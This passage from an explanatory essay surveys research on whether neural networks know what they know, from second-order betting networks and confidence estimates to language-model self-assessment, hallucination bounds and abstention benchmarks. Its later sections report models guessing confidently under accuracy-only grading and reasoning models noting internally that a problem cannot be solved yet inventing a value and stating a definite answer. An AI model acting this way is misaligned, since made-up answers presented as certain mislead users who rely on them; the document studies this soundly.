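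Redescription could still help where such signals are weakest. If the girl noticed that her rule only counts weights, she could predict that it might fail when the distances differ, even if she had never seen it fail. A confidence signal based on her past success would give her no warning until she had seen some failures. To make that prediction, she would have to examine what the rule leaves out as well as be able to state it.

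Karmiloff-Smith's theory also requires some monitoring before redescription can begin. If mastering a skill triggers redescription, some process in the child has to detect that mastery, and Karmiloff-Smith held that it does so unconsciously. A network's trainer does this monitoring by watching the error fall and deciding when to stop, and the network keeps no record of how well it did. A network that could judge its own success would therefore have a basic form of metaknowledge before it had redescribed anything.

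## Does a second network that observes the first supply the missing knowledge?

Engineers and psychologists both tried to give a network metaknowledge by adding a second network that learns to judge the first one's answers. The first-order network does the task, and the second-order network takes the first one's states as its input.

### Modules that estimate their own correctness

Smieja and Mühlenbein, who devised the dog-paw test, proposed in 1992 that engineers build systems out of "reflective" modules, which give an answer together with an estimate of whether it is correct. *Learning from Examples, Agent Teams and the Concept of Reflection* calls this estimate a confidence function and argues that combining several models works better when each has one. An engineer may do better to train several models and combine their predictions because, beyond a certain level, a single model takes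 more and more effort to improve.

Suppose one digit reader is right on 95% of upright digits and 50% of slanted ones, and another is right on 50% of upright digits and 95% of slanted ones. If half the images are slanted, each reader is right 72.5% of the time, and so is a team that picks one of them at random. If both readers accurately estimate their chance of being right on each type of digit, and the team follows the one with the higher estimate, the team is right 95% of the time. The readers are no better at reading digits than before, so the whole gain comes from information about which one to trust.

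A team of networks needs better confidence estimates than a single network that only has to reject doubtful inputs. Raising the threshold was enough to correct for contestant B's overconfidence in the quiz, but a team has to compare one module's estimates with another's. If the first digit reader reports 99% confidence on upright digits and 96% on slanted ones, the team chooses its answer in every disagreement with an accurate partner, and the team's accuracy falls back to 72.5%. The first reader's estimates still rank its own answers correctly, so its discrimination is intact, but the team also needs those estimates to be calibrated.

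In *The pandemonium system of reflective agents*, Smieja (1996) described a team of modules that divide up the possible inputs automatically as they learn. He demonstrated it on character recognition and on several artificial problems, such as separating two spirals and learning functions with sudden jumps. Postage is one such function, because the price jumps at certain weights. A small network tends to fit a slope across the jump, whereas two modules can each learn one price and report high confidence only on their own side. These confidence estimates determine which module answers, so the system has control as well as monitoring.

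*Overcome neural limitations for real world applications by providing confidence values* describes a single network that learns its task and a confidence value for its predictions at the same time. Pomerleau's driving system also chose among several networks, but it did so based on how well each one reconstructed the road image, which measures how familiar the input was. An estimate of correctness can be low even for a familiar input if the network often gets that input wrong.

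### Reading another network's hidden units

Psychologists turned to second-order networks because, they argued, a network contains knowledge that is not available to it. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, illustrate this with a network that Hinton trained in 1986 on the relationships in an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", it had to produce "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as Italian, yet some hidden units came to respond to nationality. The network used this to find the right husband, but it could not have sorted the people into two families. Cleeremans and colleagues proposed passing the hidden activities to a second network that could use them for other tasks.

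In the first test by Cleeremans and colleagues, the first-order network identified ten digit shapes with 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 output units. The second-order network received the 5 hidden activities and only had to learn to reproduce the activities of all 35 units. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second-order network's error had fallen further from its starting level than the first-order network's had. Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that the hidden units contained information about the first-order network's overall state that the network itself could not use.

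Much of this task was easy. Five of the 35 activities were copies of the second-order network's own inputs, and the first-order network calculated its ten outputs from those same five numbers. The second-order network therefore had to recover only the 20 input activities, for ten different images. The test shows that a second network can use hidden activities for a new purpose, but reproducing the first network's activities does not involve judging whether its answer is right.

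Cleeremans and colleagues therefore trained another second-order network to bet. The first-order network now had 7 input units, one for each bar of a digit on a digital watch, and 100 hidden units. The second-order network took the activities of those hidden units as input and had two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. Its target was a high bet if the first-order network had identified the digit correctly and a low bet if it had not.

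The bets became worse over the first 40 passes and then improved. The second-order network mainly bet low early on, when the first-order network misread most digits, and mainly bet high later, when most answers were right. At the turning point, which Cleeremans and colleagues called the second-order network's "most doubtful moment", the first-order network was right half the time and the bets were no better than chance.

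A judge that ignored the individual answers would produce the same curve. If the first-order network is right 10% of the time, betting low on everything is correct 90% of the time. At 50% accuracy, either constant bet is correct half the time, and at 90% accuracy, betting high on everything is correct 90% of the time. The 50% point is the best place to test whether the second-order network can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a constant bet does no better than chance there. The network showed no such ability at that point. Its bets followed the overall success rate, as contestant A's constant 70% did.

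### The comparator

The bets came from a method that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey used in 2007 to measure awareness in people. After each decision, participants bet high or low on whether it was right. A bet is advantageous if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. If participants answer better than chance but their bets are unrelated to their accuracy, the experimenters conclude that the knowledge behind the answers is unconscious.

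Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, built networks to reproduce three of these experiments. In two of them, the first-order network was an autoassociator, which learns to reproduce its input as its output. The second-order network contained a comparator, which used fixed weights to subtract each output from the corresponding input, so the second-order network learned only how to turn the differences into a bet.

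Suppose there are four positions and a stimulus appears in the second, so the input is (0, 0.9, 0, 0). The first-order network's answer is the position with the highest output.

| | Output | Input minus output |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | (0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1) |
| Wrong answer | (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.6, 0, −0.1) |

The differences are much larger for the wrong answer, which is the information needed to judge an answer. But the second-order network only multiplies the differences by weights and adds them up, so positive and negative differences can cancel. With equal weights, the sums here are −0.1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, which hides the larger mismatch. Unequal weights can do better, but no single weighted sum can measure the size of a mismatch regardless of its direction. This may be one reason the bets in these simulations were far from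 perfect.

The comparator also depends on the fact that an autoassociator's correct output is its input, so the correct answer is available even during the test. A digit reader lacks this advantage, because an image of a 3 does not contain the label "3". The nearest equivalent would be to redraw the image and compare the two versions, which can reveal that an image is unfamiliar but not that a familiar image has been given the wrong label.

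### A judge outside the causal chain

Pasquali and colleagues wanted the judging network to be independent of the causal chain from stimulus to response. If a second-order network learns to bet on the same examples that the first one is learning, it may learn only which inputs go with high bets. A card player, for example, could learn to bet high on the third deck without any idea of how accurate his own judgement is. Pasquali and colleagues connect this to Dienes and Perner's point that people must represent themselves as having the knowledge, in addition to representing its content.

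Their simulation of learning letter strings came closest to such independence. In the human experiment, people memorised strings such as TSXVPP without being told that rules governed the order of the letters. They could later tell which new strings followed the rules, but they did not take full advantage of this ability when betting.

Before the simulated task began, Pasquali and colleagues trained both networks on random patterns. The first-order network learned from only half of these patterns, so its output matched its input only some of the time. The second-order network learned to bet high on matches and low on mismatches. The experimenters then reset the first-order network's weights, froze the second-order network's weights, and trained the first-order network on the letter strings. Although the second-order network had received no letter strings during its training, its bets on them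 still carried information.

This is good evidence that skill at judging can transfer to new material. The transfer covers new patterns but not new kinds of task, since the first-order network was still reproducing its input. The designers also chose to compare inputs with outputs, which built in the assumption that a mismatch means an error. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans describe this part of the system as innate in an earlier version of the work, *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness* (2009), and accept that many other functions could have provided the independence they wanted.

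In the card game that Pasquali and colleagues simulated, players choose among four decks with different payoffs and bet on each card before turning it over. People usually start choosing good decks well before they start betting well. In the simulation, the second-order network received the first network's hidden activities, and both learned throughout the game. When the second-order network had a low learning rate, good betting lagged behind good choices, as it does in people. With a high learning rate, the lag nearly disappeared, as it does when experimenters ask people detailed questions about the decks.

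Pasquali and colleagues do not count this as knowledge available to the system, because the second-order network never represents accuracy as such. The match with human behaviour is also weak evidence for their explanation, since a slower-learning network will lag behind a faster one whatever the two are learning.

### Did the networks bet without knowledge?

The blindsight experiment is the most direct test of whether a system can perform well without metaknowledge. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects they are not aware of seeing. One such person, GY, located weak stimuli in his blind field correctly 74% of the time but bet poorly on whether he was right. He located strong stimuli correctly 90% of the time and bet well.

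Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 pairs of networks to locate stimuli and bet on their answers. They tested the networks on the same patterns (strong stimuli) and on versions with more noise (weak stimuli). The networks were right on 80% of strong stimuli and 78.5% of weak ones, but 66% of their bets on strong stimuli were advantageous, compared with only 48.5% on weak ones. Taking 50% as chance, they concluded that the networks had failed to bet advantageously on weak stimuli.

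The table of bets in *Know thyself* supports a different reading. The "advantageous" column below sums entries from that table, and the last three columns are calculated from the same entries. Gamma, the measure used earlier for feelings of knowing, is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for none.

| | Answers right | Advantageous bets | High bets on right answers | High bets on wrong answers | Gamma |
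|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, weak stimuli | 78.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 9% | 0.70 |
| Networks, strong stimuli | 80% | 66% | 63% | 22.5% | 0.71 |
| GY, weak stimuli | 74% | 32% | 16% | 23% | −0.22 |
| GY, strong stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.88 |

With weak stimuli, the networks bet high about four times as often on right answers as on wrong ones. Their discrimination was almost the same with strong stimuli. The main difference was that they bet high less readily with weak stimuli, on 31% of trials compared with 55% for strong stimuli.

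The figure of 48.5% is better than chance, even though it is below 50%. Most answers were right, so low bets were usually mistakes. If the networks had placed high bets on a random 31% of weak trials, only 39% of their bets would have been advantageous. The corresponding figure for strong stimuli is 53%. The networks beat these figures by about 9 and 13 percentage points, respectively. However, betting high on every weak stimulus, which requires no discrimination, would have been advantageous 78.5% of the time.

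The bets on weak stimuli would also have been useful in the quiz, where a wrong answer costs 4 points. A network that answered every weak stimulus would lose 0.075 points per question. If it answered only when it bet high, it would gain 0.29 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.21 points per question.

The extra noise probably explains the caution. An autoassociator reproduces the patterns it has learned better than it reproduces random noise, so noise increases the differences in the comparator even when the answer is right. The second-order network had learned to treat such differences as signs of error. But accuracy had hardly fallen, and 72% of the networks' low bets were on right answers. The noise made the networks underconfident but not much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

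Pooling all 15 pairs of networks in the table may also have inflated gamma. Some pairs may have been both more accurate and more likely to bet high than others, which would raise gamma even if no pair bet high more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The figure for wrong answers with weak stimuli depends on a few high bets, which made up 2% of all trials.

GY, by contrast, bet high no more often on right answers than on wrong ones when the stimuli were weak, so his bets gave no sign of metaknowledge. The simulation reproduced the fall in his advantageous bets but not the loss of information that caused it.

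The letter-string results raise a similar problem. After short training, the networks were right 72% of the time and 56% of their bets were advantageous. After long training, the figures were 98% and 65%. Pasquali and colleagues treat the 65% as a success, although a network that always bet high would have scored 98%. Betting high equally often but at random would have scored 48% after short training and 63% after long training, so the advantage over random betting shrank from about 8 points to less than 2. After long training, few errors remained for the judge to detect.

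People who had only memorised the strings bet high on 45% of their right answers and 33% of their wrong ones, which gives a gamma of 0.24. This is close to the 0.29 that Nelson and colleagues found for feelings of knowing. So although they bet poorly, they had some metaknowledge.

Persaud and colleagues presented betting as an objective measure of awareness. Pasquali and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a bet is "a decision about a decision" and so may be biased. A low bet, like an animal's refusal, can come from caution as well as ignorance. Seth objected in 2008 that betting measures metacognitive content rather than sensory consciousness. This objection matters a great deal for theories of consciousness, but less for the study of metaknowledge, which is concerned with metacognitive content.

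### Confidence from a single signal

A rival account doesn't need a second-order network. In signal detection theory, which describes decisions based on noisy evidence, the answer and the confidence can both come from the same signal. Suppose an observer has to say whether a stimulus is on the left or the right. The observer answers "right" if an internal signal x is positive and "left" if it is negative, and is more confident the further x is from 0. The observer bets high if x is above some value t or below −t, and low if it is in between.

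This simple model reproduces the networks' bets closely. Assume that when the stimulus is on the right, x follows a bell curve with mean m and a standard deviation of 1. For strong stimuli the calculation goes as follows:

1. The networks were right 80% of the time, so x must be above 0 in 80% of cases. This gives m = 0.84.
2. On 50.5% of all trials they were right and bet high, so x must be above t in 50.5% of cases. This gives t = 0.83.
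3. A wrong answer with a high bet requires x to be below −0.83, which happens in 4.7% of cases. That is 24% of all wrong answers.

The networks actually bet high on 22.5% of their wrong answers. For weak stimuli, the same steps give m = 0.79 and t = 1.34, and predict high bets on 8% of wrong answers, close to the actual 9%. In this model, the signal is nearly the same in both conditions, but a high bet requires about 80% confidence with strong stimuli and 89% with weak ones.

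The calculation simplifies the networks' task to a choice between two equally common options. It shows that their bets contained about as much information as a single signal would provide, though not that the networks relied on a single signal. The results therefore give no reason to prefer a second-order network to a threshold on the first network's own signal.

Pasquali and colleagues were aware of the resemblance but argued that their design differs in an important way. In signal detection models, confidence depends on how strong the signal is. Their second-order network instead uses the mismatch between input and output, so it can apply what it has learned to new material. They thought this flexibility favoured models with separate routes for making a decision and judging it.

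The two accounts predict different responses to strong but misleading signals. If noise pushes x far in the wrong direction, the single-signal observer must be confident in the wrong answer, but a judge with other information could still bet low. A second-order network is worth adding only if it catches these confident errors, because a threshold on the output scores already catches the doubtful ones, as it did in the postcode reader.

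GY's bets on weak stimuli fit neither account well. Given his accuracy and how often he bet high, the single-signal model predicts high bets on about 23% of his right answers and 5% of his wrong ones. He actually bet high on 16% of his right answers and 23% of his wrong ones. Something seems to have kept the information behind his answers from reaching his bets, and the networks had no such barrier.

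### Who judges the judge?

A second-order network is also a fixed formula, so it will bet on a paw print just as the digit reader will return a digit for it. A designer could add a third network to evaluate the second, but that network, and any added after it, would also return a value for every input.

Cleeremans and colleagues raised a related objection about consciousness, asking why representations of representations should be conscious if ordinary representations are not conscious in themselves. They answered that such representations give an agent information about its own internal states, and that this could be the basis of conscious experience in a system that had learned about itself over its development and cared about what happened to it. They did not claim that any existing network met these conditions. Pasquali and colleagues added that second-order representations are unconscious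 unless the system builds further levels above them, which seems to lead to the same regress.

The regress is less of a problem for metaknowledge than for theories of consciousness, because a judge can be useful without any check on its own accuracy. The student revising capital cities benefits from her feelings of knowing if they are accurate often enough, even if she has never checked them.

Adding more observing networks also helps little if they have no new information. A third network that receives the same states as the second can learn nothing about the first network's errors that the second could not have learned directly. Testing how well an observing network judges the first requires outside evidence, which means someone has to mark the answers.

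Errors that both networks share are a more serious problem. They can arise in at least three ways.

The second-order network may receive the same states that misled the first network. If it reads only the hidden activities, it must place the same bet on any two images that produce the same activities. A comparator has an advantage because it also receives the input.

Both networks may learn from the same wrong labels. If a trainer has labelled every 7 with a crossbar as a 4, the first-order network will learn to answer "4" and the second-order network will learn to bet high on that answer. As both networks get better at learning from these labels, the bets on the wrong answer will rise.

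The judge may also have too few errors to learn from. If a digit reader gets 99.9% of 7,000 training images right, only seven examples are errors, and betting high on everything is almost always correct. Engineers can avoid this by training the judge on images that they kept back from the first-order network. The random patterns that Pasquali and colleagues used also avoided the problem, because half of them were left unlearned and supplied plenty of mismatches.

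Shared errors limit teams of reflective modules too. If three modules each misread 10% of images independently, all three will be wrong on only one image in a thousand. If they have all learned the same mistake, they can be wrong together on one in ten, and all three confidence estimates will be high.

### The architecture in learning agents

Two of the researchers behind the betting networks returned to the design with new collaborators in *MAPS* (Vargas Mazuera, Kastel and colleagues, 2025). They combined a comparator and two betting units with a "cascade model", in which activity builds up gradually over 50 steps instead of reaching its final level at once. They repeated the blindsight and letter-string simulations, then moved on to agents that learn to play games from rewards.

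They also switched the parts on and off separately, which shows what the second-order network contributes. A short version of the work, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), gives these average results. The first two rows show the share of correct answers, and the last two show game rewards.

| Task | Neither part | Cascade only | Second-order network only | Second-order network, with cascade in both networks |
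|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Letter strings, short training | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Seaquest (submarine game) | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 6.15 |
| Asterix (treasure game) | 2.49 | 1.59 | 5.48 | 5.77 |

Most of the improvement on the pattern tasks came from the cascade. Adding only the second-order network made no significant difference to performance on the blindsight task and gave a small but significant gain on letter strings. It did improve betting. The longer manuscript of *MAPS* reports that betting accuracy in the blindsight task was 86% with a second-order network and 50% without one. The second-order network therefore learned to bet without making the first-order network noticeably better at its task, which is further evidence that judging answers and producing them are separate abilities. But the first-order network was right about 96% of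 the time, so if the two figures cover the same trials, always betting high would have been more accurate than using the second-order network's bets.

In the games, the full combination did best. In Seaquest, neither part helped alone, but together they raised the average reward to about five times the original level. These averages come from only three training runs per setting, and the Seaquest runs varied widely. In Asterix, the second-order network appeared to account for most of the gain, but its separate effect was not statistically significant.

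Vargas Mazuera and colleagues also tried the second-order network in four multi-agent games, leaving out the cascade because it would have needed too much computing time. Average rewards rose from 18.9 to 20.6 in an apple-harvesting game and from 28.1 to 28.7 in another game, and stayed at 1.2 in a game about chemical reactions. In a game about claiming territory, they rose from 63.5 to 76.5, a significant difference over ten runs. An existing method still had higher average rewards in three of the four games.

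Higher rewards show that an agent has become better at the task, but they do not show that it can tell when it is likely to fail. Training a second network can improve the first one for other reasons, for example by giving it an additional learning signal. The bets also had a different meaning in the games, because a game has no single correct answer to bet on. Vargas Mazuera and colleagues instead set the target to a high bet whenever the latest reward was above a running average of recent ones. An agent that averages 0.1 and has just received 0.2 should bet high, while one that averages 5 and has just received 4 should bet low, even though the second agent plays far better.

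## Can networks trained on language report what they know?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It receives the text so far and uses the softmax formula to give every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, a program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment in a large collection of human writing. In post-training, developers then turn it into a useful assistant, often by rewarding replies that people or automatic checks rate highly.

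Language models can be used to test two claims from the early period. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith held that ordinary training leaves a network's knowledge unavailable to the network itself, and Dennett suspected that language is what makes it available. Unlike the digit reader, a language model can output "I don't know" from the start, because people often write those words. It is still unclear whether a model produces them when it lacks an answer and not when it has one.

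### Training a model to predict its own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) examined models built by Anthropic, the largest of which had 52 billion adjustable numbers. Most of the tests used models that had only been pretrained.

The first tests used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the probabilities that the largest model gave to the letters were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. Showing it 20 worked examples did not help. As with an extra output unit for "not a digit", providing the option did not ensure that the model used it when it should.

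Next, they had the model judge its own answers. After the model answered a question, a new prompt gave it the question and answer and asked whether the answer was true. Without worked examples, the probability it gave to "true" usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With examples, the largest model separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, and it did better on short questions when the prompt also listed several other answers it had given. But the prompt didn't show that the answer was the model's own, so the model was judging a claim about the world rather than judging itself.

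To get closer to metaknowledge, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one:

1. The model answered each trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. The experimenters marked the answers. If 20 were right, the question went into a new training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
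3. They added one output to the model and trained the whole model to give the probability of "I know" after reading the question.

The best output for this question is 20/30, or 0.67, for the same reason that the output for an ambiguous stroke settles at the share of writers who meant a 1. The added output serves the same purpose as a second-order network, but here training also changed the network it evaluates.

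The table gives the results for the largest model. Each figure is the chance that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
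| Writing short programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The score of 0.864 on trivia corresponds to a gamma of about 0.73, far above the 0.29 that Nelson and colleagues found for feelings of knowing. The comparison favors the model because the students ranked only questions they had already failed to answer.

Some discrimination carried over to tasks outside the training set, but calibration often did not. After training on trivia, the model gave low scores to nearly all the story completions, including those it could get right. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Training on story completions as well lowered the score to 0.108. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model's scores already ranked the problems well, but further training lowered its Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. Anyone who wants trustworthy probabilities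 on a new kind of task therefore has to mark some answers to it first.

The scores responded to new information. The largest model assigned an 18% probability to knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When the prompt began with an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the figure rose to 78%, although the model had been trained only on questions without added context. For maths problems, good hints raised the score more than misleading ones, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it. Memorising which questions were hard could not explain these changes, because the questions stayed the same.

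Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage. They had hoped that examples in the prompt would make this work well on new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they used the added output instead. Their main evidence of metaknowledge is therefore a number that the experimenters read from that output rather than text the model wrote.

### A refusal that recognition switches off

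Later chat models used ordinary words to decline some questions, and researchers looked inside them to find what triggered these refusals. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce one layer's activity using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit corresponds to a direction, a pattern of activity in the original layer that an experimenter can strengthen or weaken.

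Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Adjusting these directions made the model refuse questions about people and things it recognised, or invent details about ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is evidence that the directions help cause refusals and are not merely correlated with them.

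A related finding comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes the mechanism in that study as a default refusal that "known entity" features suppress. For a question about someone's career, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The question activates a tendency to decline.
2. If the network recognises the name, the recognition signal suppresses that tendency.
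3. Other parts of the network supply the details, and the model answers.

An unfamiliar name produces no recognition signal, so the language model declines to answer, as it does by default. The digit reader, by contrast, answered by default unless something outside it intervened.

The mechanism can fail when the network recognizes a name but lacks the facts. Suppose the training text mentioned a minor novelist several times without naming her books. A user asks for the title of her first novel, and her name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal. The network still has to produce a next word, so it makes up a plausible title. Ferrando and colleagues caused made-up answers of this general kind by intervening in the network. Their experiment shows that false recognition can cause such answers, but not what share of ordinary made-up answers it causes.

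Engineers in the 1990s had to build familiarity checks themselves and connect them to a refusal. Here training produced the check, and the network acts on it, so monitoring and control happen inside the same network. The check still measures familiarity, not truth. When *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* tested Google's small model in Arabic, the model confidently said the Eiffel Tower was in Dubai. The recognition mechanism worked on this false belief just as it did on true ones.

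Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained on a version of the model from before chat training. The directions they found still controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that chat training made use of a signal that already existed. If so, pretraining had taught the network to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and chat training connected that distinction to declining to answer. This is a serious exception to Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's claim, but a narrow one, because it concerns names and not knowledge in general.

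### Calibrated text and false birthdays

A pretrained model's probabilities can perfectly reflect its uncertainty even when its replies are false. Suppose its training text never gives a certain person's birthday. If the model has to name a date, it can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability. But the program that writes the reply picks one of them, so the reader sees a definite date that is wrong 364 times out of 365.

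Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a minimum rate for such errors, which the field calls hallucinations. They related writing true statements to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements to be judged come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random falsehoods. The model acts as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

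error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The inequality holds because each kind of misjudgement implies false output. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives it a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the model rejects true statements, it gives each a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model must still produce low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. The few true ones can make up only a small part of that output, so most of it must be false.

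A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements and δ is 0, at least 19% of its replies must be false. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after pretraining, because otherwise a model could reduce its cross-entropy by making all its high-probability statements a little more or less likely.

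A second result covers facts that follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This bound uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more she has not seen at all. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the proof already allows for them.

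Some systems can still avoid false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. Like a symbolic program with a table of capitals, it would do well because it can detect when a search has failed. But it would imitate human writing poorly, and its δ would be large. The result therefore applies to pretrained models that imitate text well after limited training, and post-training could in principle sacrifice some of that imitation for reliability.

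### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the false answers that models still make up after post-training. When a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is worthwhile however unlikely the guess is to be right. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. If developers choose training methods by their scores on such tests, they will tend to choose methods that encourage guessing.

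*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined many more questions and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* then tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they did not agree. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty for errors, and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

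| Model | Right / wrong / declined, one answer | Right / wrong / declined, with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The comparison removed many more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5's wrong answers fell by 30 percentage points and its right answers by 7. The models' answers therefore varied more when they were wrong, so repeated answers contained information about the models' ignorance that a single answer did not. But the comparison also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so anyone who ranked them by accuracy alone would have concluded that it made them worse.

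Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in each test question. If models should answer only when their confidence is above t, the penalty for an error should be t/(1 − t), so a 75% threshold requires a penalty of 3 points. When the prompts included a rule equivalent to a 1-point penalty, the four models scored higher under that rule than when they weren't told it, even without the comparison. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. The models could therefore adjust their willingness to answer to some extent.

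They did not adjust it enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero when they did not compare two answers. Declining every question would have earned more. The experiment used default settings and did not equalise costs, and the models have since had successors, so the figures are better evidence about that generation of models than about which company's model was best.

Grading probably isn't the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to post-training, where the people who rate replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can learn to sound sure from their ratings even if no benchmark influences its developers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this as a separate explanation, alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every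 input. That proof seems to conflict with the program that has a database and a calculator. The conflict largely disappears if a refusal counts as a failure to match the standard, because the program avoids false answers by refusing.

The experiment on scoring rules also does not test the causal claim. It shows that a different rule would make a cautious system look better, not that developers would build more cautious systems if leaderboards adopted the rule. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and this happened while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows stated rules well may still misjudge what users want.

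Post-training also affects calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same change in a model trained on human feedback, but temperature scaling with a constant of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. Reward training therefore seems to have exaggerated their model's confidence signal more than destroyed it.

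### Questions that nobody could answer

A system should decline to answer some questions however much it knows. For example, no one can say how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential details or rest on false assumptions, and others concern unknown facts, matters of opinion or events after the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues made maths problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

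In a test of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, some models declined almost every question in one set about things nobody knows, and almost none in a set of medical questions with missing information. Size made little difference. Three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion adjustable numbers, declined at similar rates on average. Another model marked the answers and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

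Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, were worse at declining to answer. Their training usually rewards correct final answers in subjects like maths. Two reasoning models were on average 24% less likely to decline when they should have than the models they were built from. This drop also appeared in maths and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. Raising the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 word fragments improved its accuracy further but did not make it decline more often, and on one set of maths problems it declined less. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

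Kirichenko and colleagues traced the change through the stages of another model's post-training. Learning from example replies and human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. A final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made abstention worse. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account well, because every refusal counts as a failure under such a reward. It is also more direct evidence than a survey of benchmarks, since it compares the same model before and after the reward.

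The reasoning chains often contained doubts that the final answers left out. A model might write that a detail was missing, then make up a value for it and report a definite result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable but do not then decline to answer it. A prompt that described when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, with few additional unnecessary refusals.

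Recognising that a question is unanswerable is not quite the same as metaknowledge. If a question omits the dog's weight, a model could learn to notice the omission as part of its ability to do the task itself. A model might handle all such questions well and still invent birthdays it doesn't know, or it might admit not knowing a birthday and still answer a question that lacks the necessary information. The benchmark therefore tests whether models decline to answer when a question gives them reason to, more than whether they know the limits of their own knowledge.

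### Tests that ignore what a model says about itself

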